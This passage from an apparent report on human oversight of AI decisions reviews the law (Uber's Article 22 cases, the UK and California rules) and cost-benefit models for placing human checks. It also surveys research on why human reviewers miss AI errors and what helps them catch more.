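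The court found that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated. Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

The court reasoned that Uber hadn't shown the manual investigations to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, says this overturned the lower court's decision on the point.

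The court required the company to show that a person had made a real contribution to the decision. A written protocol wasn't enough, but a record of what the employee had opened, whom they had asked and why they had agreed with the software might have been. The interview persuaded the court because it gave the employee a source of information besides the software, though it doesn't prove that the employee reached the right answer.

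The court also ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions. A district court later imposed a €584,000 penalty because Uber hadn't obeyed the order, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, a drivers' union that helped bring the case.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about EUR 825 million. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to tell people how a company uses their data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that software deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without any human review. Uber has appealed.

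A newer Dutch case concerns decisions that software makes much faster. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), the claimants allege that Uber's software breaches Article 22 when it sets drivers' pay and assigns rides, and that none of the exceptions applies. If a court agrees, it's hard to see where Uber could put a reviewer, since nobody can study every ride before a driver receives the offer.

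### The UK and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" in general, but ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify.

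The Act also makes failing the test less serious. An organisation may generally let software make significant decisions alone if it informs people and lets them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

California's regulations on automated decision-making define human involvement more fully. They cover significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any condition is not met, the business has to notify people in advance, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is when people can appeal to a reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

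Under this definition, the bank can't count loan officers as human involvement if their screen shows only a score and an "approve" button, because they can't analyse other relevant information. The bank has a better case if officers can open the full application with one click, though a regulator might still ask whether they actually open it.

Under the GDPR, the UK Act and these regulations, a company that adds a real reviewer avoids the duties attached to automated decisions. This gives companies a reason to add the cheapest reviewer who will pass the test, so the protection depends heavily on how strictly regulators apply that test.

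California's SB 1120 specifies where health insurers must leave the decision to a person. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

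SB 1120 is more specific than the AI Act about who must review a case and what they must consider. But it doesn't set a minimum time for the review or stop the reviewer from seeing the software's recommendation first. A physician could agree with the software every time and still comply, as long as they had really considered each case. An outsider would struggle to tell such reviews from the quick sign-offs that patients have accused some insurers' doctors of giving.

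### Whether requiring a person helps

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules like these can do harm. Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some emphasised that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human input to be "meaningful". All assumed that people could notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concluded from earlier research that people mostly can't do this reliably.

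According to Green, a rule built on that assumption gives false security. Suppose an agency is considering software that wrongly refuses one benefit claim in ten. The agency might reject the software if nobody checked the output, but accept it because a caseworker will review each refusal. If the caseworker misses most of the errors, the agency has accepted a bad system that the review makes only slightly safer. When someone is harmed, the agency and the vendor can also blame the caseworker.

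Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. This proposal is for governments. A private company has no obvious equivalent of public approval, but it could still test its reviewers before launch.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a legal duty to review is useful even when reviewers are poor at the task, because someone then has to assign the work, keep records and answer for the result. Drivers could take Uber to court over its symbolic reviews because Article 22 made the human role legally important. The AI Act also places its duties on companies rather than individual reviewers, which makes it harder for a company to shift all the blame to a reviewer.

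The Uber cases partly support this reply. The court ruled against Uber, which couldn't show what its reviewers had contributed, and the regulator fined it for having no review. Neither case involved the situation that worries Green most, a company with trained reviewers, full records and a low catch rate. The fine also came four years after the conduct ended, and Uber may still overturn it.

Researchers could get better evidence by planting known errors in AI output before and after an oversight rule takes effect, both at companies that must follow it and at similar companies that needn't. The AI Act may make this comparison possible, because systems sold before December 2027 can be exempt from duties that apply to newer ones. Companies that rush to buy before the deadline may differ from those that wait, though. If reviewers caught about as many errors without the duty as with it, that would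 count against the claim that the duty improves reviews.

To settle the argument, researchers would need purchasing records and error reports as well as catch rates, because a duty could work by making companies fix or withdraw bad systems. If managers approved systems with known faults because "a human will check", Green's worry would be justified. But managers, perhaps at the same company, might also use review records to correct those faults, in which case the duty would have helped even with mediocre reviewers.

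### What the designer still decides

Under every rule above, the company decides how long a reviewer has for each case. If the company keeps cutting that time, a court would probably call the review symbolic at some point, but none of the rules defines that point.

The law gives somewhat more direction about what reviewers see on screen. California's rules require access to relevant information, and the AI Act will require systems whose output people can interpret. Designers still choose what reviewers see first and how easily they can disagree. A bank can show the score in large red type above the application, or ask the officer to record a view before seeing the score. It can let the officer disagree with one click or require a written explanation.

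The company also decides how to staff the queue, what happens when a reviewer is unsure and whether a second person checks a sample of the approvals. None of these rules requires it to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. A lender could give trained officers full authority, complete files and a detailed log, and they could still miss four out of five wrong refusals. The lender and its regulator probably wouldn't know unless the lender chose to test the officers.

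## How to calculate where a check is worth its cost

Where the law leaves the placement of a check to the company, the company can start by comparing what the check costs with the losses it prevents. For a single check this takes four numbers:

- p, the chance that an output is wrong
- d, the reviewer's catch rate
- L, the average loss when a wrong output takes effect
- c, the cost of reviewing one output

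Reviewing an output prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so the check is worth its cost when that amount is greater than c.

Suppose 2% of the online shop's refunds over $200 are wrong, each wrong refund costs the shop $400 on average, and each six-minute review costs $3. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors saves an average of $6.40 per refund reviewed (0.02 × 0.8 × $400), more than twice the cost of the review. A reviewer who catches 30% saves only $2.40, so the shop loses an average of 60 cents per review. The shop breaks even when the reviewer catches 37.5% of the errors, which is $3 ÷ (0.02 × $400).

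A check can pay for itself while the process still loses a lot of money. In the earlier comparison of three shops, Shop B had an agent that got 15% of refunds wrong and a reviewer who caught 18% of those errors. At $400 per error, even that reviewer saves $10.80 per refund, because the agent makes so many errors. But the shop still pays 123 wrong refunds in every thousand, which cost it $49,200. The formula only compares having the check with not having it, so it can't show whether the shop should use this agent at all.

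Reviewers also wrongly change some correct outputs. If f is the share of correct outputs they change and R is the cost of each such mistake, the check is worth its cost when p × d × L is greater than c + (1 − p) × f × R. Shop C's reviewer wrongly changed about 2.5% of the correct refunds. If the reviewer in the first example did the same, and each mistake cost $100 in complaints and lost business, the cost of every review would rise by $2.45 and the break-even catch rate would rise from 37.5% to 68%. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would still save money, but only 95 cents per refund.

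### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced the same problem before AI. In *Plan para que el coste total sea mínimo*, a chapter of the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming asks whether a manufacturer should test parts when they arrive or wait for the finished product to fail. Testing one part costs k1, and repairing a product that fails because of a bad part costs k2. The manufacturer should test every part if the share of bad parts is above k1/k2, and none if it is below. This is the break-even rule for a tester who catches every bad part (d = 1), with c = k1 and L = k2.

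When errors occur at random and at a steady rate, the cheapest choice is to test either every part or none. Each part is equally likely to be bad, so if testing one saves money, so does testing the next. Deming describes a television manufacturer that tested every incoming circuit at 30 cents each, although only about 1.5 in 10,000 were bad and replacing a bad one later cost $30. The tests cost nearly 30 cents more per circuit than they saved, or almost $18 for a television with 60 circuits.

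Deming also applied the rule to office work. At one bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500 on average, so the break-even error rate was one in 2,000. The department made at least one error per 1,000 transactions, so Deming concluded that the bank should check them all. His calculation assumed that checkers catch every error, though he warned that they may find only half, or two-thirds at best. With one error per 1,000 transactions and a catch rate of 50%, each check saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $500, or 25 cents, which is the same as its cost. For critical work, Deming preferred to have two people do the same calculation independently and let a machine compare the results.

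The rule also assumes that someone tests the final product before it leaves, according to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter that summarises the rule. In a factory, a bad part that nobody tested on arrival therefore shows up later as a failed product. The shop has no such final test, so if nobody reviews a wrong refund, the money goes out and the shop may never find out about the loss.

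An AI agent's error rate may also change. It can jump when the vendor updates the model or when customers start sending a new kind of forged receipt. For supplies whose quality varies unpredictably, Deming recommends rules by Joyce Orsini. A manufacturer should test everything if a late repair costs at least 1,000 times as much as a test, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, it should test 200 items from each batch, and the rest only if any of the 200 is bad. The shop's ratio is $400 to $3, or about 133, so it would take samples.

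Even where the rule is to inspect nothing, Deming wants the buyer to keep checking some incoming items. Otherwise nobody would notice if the error rate crossed the break-even point. This is another reason for the shop to sample its small refunds.

### Checks along a chain of steps

An agent's work usually consists of several steps, and an error tends to cost more the later someone catches it. Deming estimates that correcting a clerical error after several stages can cost 20, 50 or 100 times as much as catching it at the start. In *The Last Cheap Moment*, Gothelf, who writes about product design, suggests a rule of thumb for AI workflows, which is to put the check one step before the step where reversing course gets expensive. Gothelf uses agents that collect themes, propose article ideas and then outline the chosen one. Gothelf checks the ideas, though most people would check the outline.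 Someone who first sees nearly finished work has to approve it or start over, and Gothelf thinks they will usually approve it.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, replace the rule of thumb with a calculation. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images, and found a recurring pattern with four parts:

- Confirm: the user checks whether the result so far is right.
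- Diagnose: if it's wrong, the user goes through the steps one at a time, starting after the last one they had verified, until they find the first error.
- Correct: the user tells the agent what went wrong.
- Redo: the agent repeats the faulty step and everything after it, up to the checkpoint.

Confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing all take time, and the model selects the checkpoints that minimize the expected total. For each possible next checkpoint, it starts with the time to confirm. If everything is right, it adds the expected time for the rest of the task. If something is wrong, it adds the time to diagnose, correct and redo, plus the expected time to finish from just before the error. The model weights these outcomes by the chance that the first error falls at each step, and assumes that every step after the first error is also wrong.

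Because there is always a check at the end, the algorithm starts there and works backwards. It first calculates the expected time when only the last step remains, then uses that figure to find the best next checkpoint when two steps remain, then three, and so on back to the start. Zhou and colleagues leave correction time out of this search because the user has to correct every error whichever schedule they follow.

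Suppose a task has three steps, each 80% reliable, and the user checks after every step. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time. One time in five, the user finds that a step is wrong and spends two more units diagnosing and redoing it. They must then confirm the new attempt, which has the same chance of being wrong. If V is the expected time for one step, V = 1 + 0.2 × (2 + V), which gives 1.75. The three steps therefore take 5.25 units on average.

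Now suppose the user checks only at the end. Confirming still takes one unit, and 51.2% of the time all three steps are right. If not, diagnosing and redoing take four units in total wherever the first error is. An error in step 1 takes one unit to find and three to redo, while an error in step 3 takes three units to find and one to redo. The user then has one, two or three steps left to get right. The same method gives 1.75 units for one remaining step and 2.95 for two. The expected time T for all three is therefore:

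T = 1 + 0.2 × (4 + T) + 0.16 × (4 + 2.95) + 0.128 × (4 + 1.75)

This gives 4.56 units, so checking only at the end is faster. With less reliable steps the order reverses:

| Reliability of each step | Check every step | Check only at the end | Fastest schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.25 | 4.56 | Only at the end (4.56) |
| 70% | 6.86 | 6.95 | After step 2 and at the end (6.50) |
| 60% | 9.00 | 10.04 | Every step (9.00) |

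In the two middle columns, the user keeps to the same policy after an error, while in the last column they choose the best next checkpoint each time. The two simple policies take equally long when steps are about 71% reliable. Near that point, the backward calculation finds a schedule between them that takes less time than either.

Longer tasks follow the same pattern. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the fastest schedule had a check at nearly every step when steps were 70% reliable or worse, and a single check at the end when they were 99% reliable. When four middle steps were less reliable than the rest, the checks in the fastest schedule clustered around those four. A company that knows where its agent tends to fail can therefore save time by concentrating checks there instead of spacing them evenly.

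The researchers then tested their schedules on 48 people. Each person supervised a simulated agent on three types of task: filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. They did each type once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. With intermediate checks, the average time fell from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 people (81%) preferred them. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent's error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

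A company would probably save less time than the researchers found. They fixed the agent's speed and mistakes in advance, and both runs in every comparison contained an error. By the reliability figures they used, about a third of runs would have had no error, and in those runs extra checks only take up time. More reliable agents would reduce the benefit further.

The model also assumes that people recognise an error when they see one. In the first study, with eight people, participants missed an error in five of the 40 trials. Missing an error is worse than finding it late, because the user marks the step as correct and later searches start after that step.

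Finally, the model minimises the user's time and ignores harm to anyone else. It assumes the agent can redo every step, which isn't true of a refund by bank transfer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest adding other kinds of cost and requiring checks before high-stakes actions. A designer could combine the two calculations by first placing a check before any irreversible step where p × d × L is greater than c, then using the time model for the steps in between.

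### Routing by confidence

The calculations so far don't distinguish between refunds. If the shop can tell which refunds are more likely to be wrong, it can review those and let the others through. Deming describes a version of this for factories. In one example, a full test costs $1.20 and a rough test costs 10 cents. If the rough test clears 60% of the parts and only the rest get the full test, the manufacturer saves 62 cents per part. Deming requires that the rough test never clear a part that the full test would reject.

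Companies often use some measure of an AI system's own confidence as a rough test of whether a person should check its output. One common measure is how many answers agree when the model answers the same question several times. The company sets a threshold, lets the AI handle the cases above it and sends the rest to people.

Suppose a holiday sale brings 240 refunds over $200 in a day, and the shop has one reviewer with time for 80. As before, 2% of the refunds are wrong overall, each error costs $400, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors they see. The shop has sorted past refunds by the agent's confidence and found these error rates:

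| Agent's confidence | Refunds a day | Share wrong | Wrong refunds a day | Saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 120 | 0.5% | 0.6 | $1.60 |
| High | 60 | 1% | 0.6 | $3.20 |
| Medium | 40 | 3% | 1.2 | $9.60 |
| Low | 20 | 12% | 2.4 | $38.40 |

At $3 per review, checking the three least confident groups is worth the cost, but that would take 120 reviews a day and the reviewer has time for only 80. The reviewer should start with the least confident cases and work upwards, which covers the low and medium groups and 20 refunds from the high group. This catches about three wrong refunds a day. Reviewing 80 refunds at random would catch 1.3, and reviewing all 240 would catch 3.8 at three times the cost. The threshold here is set by the fixed number of reviewers, and hiring someone to check the other 40 high-confidence refunds would gain the shop only $8 a day.

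*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the effect of a queue. In its model, the system hands a case to an expert when the expected cost of the AI's error exceeds the cost of adding a case to the queue. That cost includes the expert's time and the delay to everyone behind, so the threshold rises with the backlog. If each extra review at the shop caused $7 of delay on top of its $3 cost, only the 20 low-confidence refunds would still be worth reviewing. In a simulation on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue reduced costs when cases piled up but made no difference when the experts kept up.

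A threshold can't catch errors that the AI makes with high confidence. The shop in the example still pays about 1.8 wrong refunds a day. The reviewer sees about 0.8 of these and misses the error. The other 1.0 never reach the reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer wouldn't stop them. An agent that accepts a forged receipt once will probably accept it ten times out of ten, so its answers will agree. Confidence therefore doesn't meet Deming's condition for a rough test.

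These errors are also hard to learn from. As Saketos and colleagues point out, the system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. Suppose 4% of the refunds in some group are wrong, but the first 20 the reviewer checks are all right, which has a 44% chance of happening. If the shop concludes that the group is safe and stops reviewing it, it will never get the evidence to correct that mistake.

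Their algorithm handles this by using the lowest accuracy that the evidence so far can reasonably support at each level of confidence, so it sends more cases to people until it has enough evidence. The shop could apply a simple version of this. To be 95% sure that a group's error rate is below the break-even point of about 0.9%, it would need about 320 correct refunds in a row. Saketos and colleagues also assume that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same over time. A company whose vendor keeps updating the model can't assume that, so it would still have to review a random sample of cases where the model is confident.

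Research on when a system should hand a case to a person is called "learning to defer". Usually, a model learns from past cases where the AI was right and where the human expert was, then sends each new case to whichever is more likely to get it right. This can lead to different choices from a simple confidence threshold. If the AI is 70% likely to be right about a blurred photograph and the reviewer is 60% likely, the case should stay with the AI, even though its confidence is low.

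Most of this work learns the rule once, from existing data, as *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes, and only recent papers include limits on workload. It has also tended to treat the human expert as equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models accuracy as rising while the person warms up and falling as cases accumulate. The system learns to save the person for hard cases, leave more to the AI once the person is tired, and keep the total number of handovers within set limits. It beat earlier methods on several image-classification datasets, but the experts were simulated, with fatigue curves based on psychological research, so the result may not hold if real reviewers tire differently.

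Fatigue also affects whether a single check is worth its cost. If the shop's reviewer catches 80% of errors at 10 a.m. and 30% at 5 p.m., the review saves more money than it costs in the morning but not in the afternoon.

### Judgements behind the numbers

Someone has to decide whose losses count in L. When the shop's agent wrongly refuses a $240 refund, the customer loses $240, but the shop may lose only $30 in complaints and future sales. Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong and a reviewer would catch 80% of those. Reviewing a refusal then saves $9.60 on average if the shop counts the customer's loss, and $1.20 if it counts only its own. If a review costs $3, it is worth doing only if the shop counts the customer's loss. Even the shop's own loss is uncertain. Deming thought the business lost through dissatisfied customers could be enormous and was impossible to estimate.

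Rare disasters are difficult to price because nobody knows p. Suppose an agent's worst possible mistake would cost $10 million and a reviewer would catch it 80% of the time. If the mistake happens once in a million actions, a $3 check saves $8 on average. If it happens once in 10 million, the check saves 80 cents. A company can't easily use its own records to tell which rate is right. Deming calculates that if one part in 5,000 is defective, a manufacturer would have to inspect 80,000 parts to find about 16 bad ones, and the estimated rate would still have a standard error of 25%. For an error that occurs once in a million actions, a company would have to check 16 million actions to get the same precision.

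British workplace safety law deals with this uncertainty by favouring safety in the comparison. The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes a 1949 court ruling that an employer may leave out a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses this as a number, the disproportion factor. A measure is not worth taking if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than the factor, which rises with the scale of the possible harm. HSE has no formula for the factor and judges each case separately, but one of its rules of thumb is a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers.

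If the $10 million mistake were an injury to workers that happened once in five million actions, the check would save $1.60 and cost $3. It would fail the ordinary break-even test, but its cost is less than twice what it saves, so with a factor of 3 the employer would have to run it. The shop has no such duty for refunds, though a company could choose its own factor for errors it could never undo.

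Deming's rule and the models by Zhou, Saketos and their colleagues all assume that the person checking finds every error, so a company that uses them has to supply the catch rate, d, itself. The people it might ask often have an interest in the answer. A product manager who wants to launch an unreliable agent benefits from a high estimate, because the check then appears to make the agent safe, while a manager who wants to cut reviewing staff benefits from a low one. The company can get a better figure by planting known errors and measuring the share that reviewers catch, but that figure can go out of date.

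Deming notes that inspectors are especially likely to miss defects when they are rare, so d may fall as the agent improves. Suppose a better agent gets only 1% of the shop's large refunds wrong. If the reviewer still catches 80% of the errors, each review saves $3.20, which just covers its $3 cost. If the reviewer has grown used to seeing correct refunds and catches only 50%, each review saves only $2, and the shop won't know this unless it measures the catch rate again.

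## What reviewers catch, and what helps them catch more

Measured catch rates are often low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the errors that the researchers had planted. They missed omissions about as often as factual errors. At that catch rate, the online shop's $3 check on large refunds would cost more than it saved, since it breaks even at a catch rate of 37.5%.

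Reviewers miss errors because their attention fades, errors are rare, the machine's answer influences theirs, and they lose the skill to judge it. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Attention fades when people watch for something that seldom happens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, after British radar operators began missing signals late in their watches. In an experiment published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter or more in each later half-hour. An employee who watches the shop's agent pay small refunds, ready to step in, has a similar job. Mackworth's figures may not apply to the reviewer of large refunds, whose work is less monotonous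 because each request needs an answer.

Rare errors are easy to miss, even for someone alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. People who mostly see healthy cells become more inclined to answer "healthy". At the shop, 98% of large refunds are correct, so the reviewer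 may become inclined to approve.

A machine's answer also influences the person checking it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Some worked alone, while others saw part or all of an AI fact-checker's output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. When its verdict was right, showing the verdict with its evidence and reasoning raised participants' accuracy from 71% to 86%. When the verdict was wrong, participants who saw the same display were significantly less accurate than those working alone, who were right 61.5% of the time. Overall, the display did not significantly improve accuracy.

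The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had warned participants that the verdict could be wrong, but the warning didn't prevent automation bias. This suggests that the EU AI Act's requirement that vendors help reviewers stay aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it.

Skill fades more slowly. In her essay *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the cases the machine can't handle, while taking away the practice they need to handle them. She didn't test this in an experiment, but there is now some medical evidence for it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational,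 so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

Office workers may give up practice voluntarily. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said generative AI often did worse work than they could, but that they would often use it anyway. The study identifies lost skill as a risk, but it relies on the recruiters' own accounts.

### How better AI can mean worse checking

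A better agent makes fewer errors, which gives the reviewer fewer to find and more reason to trust the next output. Both can lower the catch rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of verifying highly accurate output can therefore rise. But a lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through, as the results from Wolfe and colleagues show:

| Pictures containing a tool | Share of tools missed | Missed tools per 1,000 pictures |
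|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The volunteers missed a much larger share of the tools, but fewer in total because there were fewer to find. A better agent leads to more undetected errors only if the share that reviewers miss grows faster than the number of errors shrinks. If the shop's error rate falls from 2% to 1% but its reviewer's catch rate drops from 80% to 50%, the shop pays five wrong refunds per thousand instead of four.

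A drop that large is more likely if the reviewer also stops trying. Suppose careful reading always reveals the right answer, but the reviewer finds it worth the effort only if the agent is wrong more than 10% of the time. If the agent is wrong 25% of the time, they read everything and get every decision right. If it is wrong 5% of the time, they approve everything without careful reading, and 5% of their decisions are wrong. Dell’Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* develops a fuller version of this model, in which decisions are perfect with either a useless machine or a flawless one, and worse in between.

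Paying reviewers for accuracy becomes expensive for the same reason. If careful reading takes $1 worth of effort and the AI is right 90% of the time, reading changes the outcome one time in ten, so the company would have to pay a bonus of at least $10 per correct decision to make reading worthwhile. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the bonus would have to be at least $100. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of getting people to make any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds that a more capable AI doesn't always raise the quality of work, because workers may respond by delegating more and verifying less.

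Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters before chatbots became common. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications, the first 12 for practice, and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were correct. Some recruiters received no recommendations. The others received recommendations that were 100%, 85% or 75% accurate, and knew how accurate theirs were.

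Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and followed its advice more often. They also did worse on a score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On the decisions alone, the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

The experiment's results don't clearly show that good AI makes people careless, though it is often cited as proof. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's tables that recruiters were right about 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The better AI alone was right 85% of the time. Recruiters who used it must therefore have overridden many correct recommendations, which does not look like carelessness. Collins also notes that the two groups read slightly different descriptions of their AI, such as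 "very well" and "well", so the wording could have caused the difference. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The nearest large test is a randomised trial at Yale, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a financial report. Each worked with one of 13 language models or without AI, and experts graded the results out of seven.

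On writing and analysis tasks, people without AI scored 3.52 on average, and people who used a model scored 4.34. Merali also had the experts grade the models' own answers, which ranged from about 3.3 for the weaker models to more than 6 for the strongest. Yet people who used the strongest models scored about the same as those who used the weakest, around 4.35. Each year of model progress did cut the time per task by about 8%.

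The flat grades don't support Dell'Acqua's claim that a better AI can lead to worse results, but they show no benefit to quality from a better AI either. The trial also didn't test review, because participants did the tasks with a chatbot instead of approving a finished answer. Some may have used the chatbot for only part of the work, or stopped once they expected a grade of 5, which earned the full bonus. The trial does suggest that people who rework the output of a much stronger AI can make it worse. A checkpoint with only "approve" and "reject" buttons wouldn't carry quite the same risk.

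### Reviewing finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied review directly in three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and trusted it anyway.

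The second study compared three ways to summarise an agent's work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they saw a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. For example, a flowchart can show that an agent looked up a price without showing that it looked up the wrong one.

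In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the agent's ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because participants rejected fewer correct answers. They also took about 40 seconds less to identify a wrong answer. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display.

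Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work than participants did here, because participants knew they were looking for errors, errors were common, and they had about five minutes for each answer. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the new display.

AI can also hide mistakes by making a document look finished. Atlassian asked 903 office workers to evaluate a proposal to reduce IT support requests, which had two deliberate flaws. It didn't explain how to get employees to use a new help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by support requests. Compared with readers of an unpolished draft, readers of an AI-polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second. They also spent 62% more time reviewing it, so review time would have been a misleading measure of care. Polish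 made no meaningful difference to how often managers or people aged 46 and over found the flaws.

This is a company's own study, and it reports relative changes without the underlying detection rates. Drops from 50% to 39% and from 5% to 3.9% are both 22% declines, but only the first would matter much to an employer.

### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The abstract on The Living Library gives the total as 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This is a demanding comparison, since a team can do better than the person alone and still do worse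 than the AI alone.

The average includes both gains and losses. Adding the AI improved results where people alone outperformed it, but adding a person made results worse where the AI was better. MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers work, also lists creating content among the tasks where combining people and AI is most likely to succeed.

A check is therefore most promising where the reviewer knows or can find out something the agent can't. The shop's reviewer might know that a courier damaged a van of lamps last week, or might phone a customer whose story seems inconsistent. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary has no such advantage. The experiments mostly used older AI. People now outperform AI on fewer tasks, but they may still do better on some cases within a task.

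Jain and colleagues used the AI fact-checker's confidence to find such cases. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. Taking the majority answer from several people per sentence raised the human figure to 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

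The researchers then showed people the fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict. This raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Unlike the full display, the evidence helped people when the AI's verdict was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong.

These gains took a lot of work. Without assistance, people rated about 25 sentences an hour, and each sentence received about 5.5 ratings. At that rate, checking the 280 sentences would take about 61 hours and produce about 31 more correct answers, or about two hours of work per extra correct answer. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

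The best design also changed over time. In a later round with people from the same pool, individual accuracy across all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. A company that tests a review screen at launch may therefore need to test it again once its staff have some practice.

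### Testing the remedies

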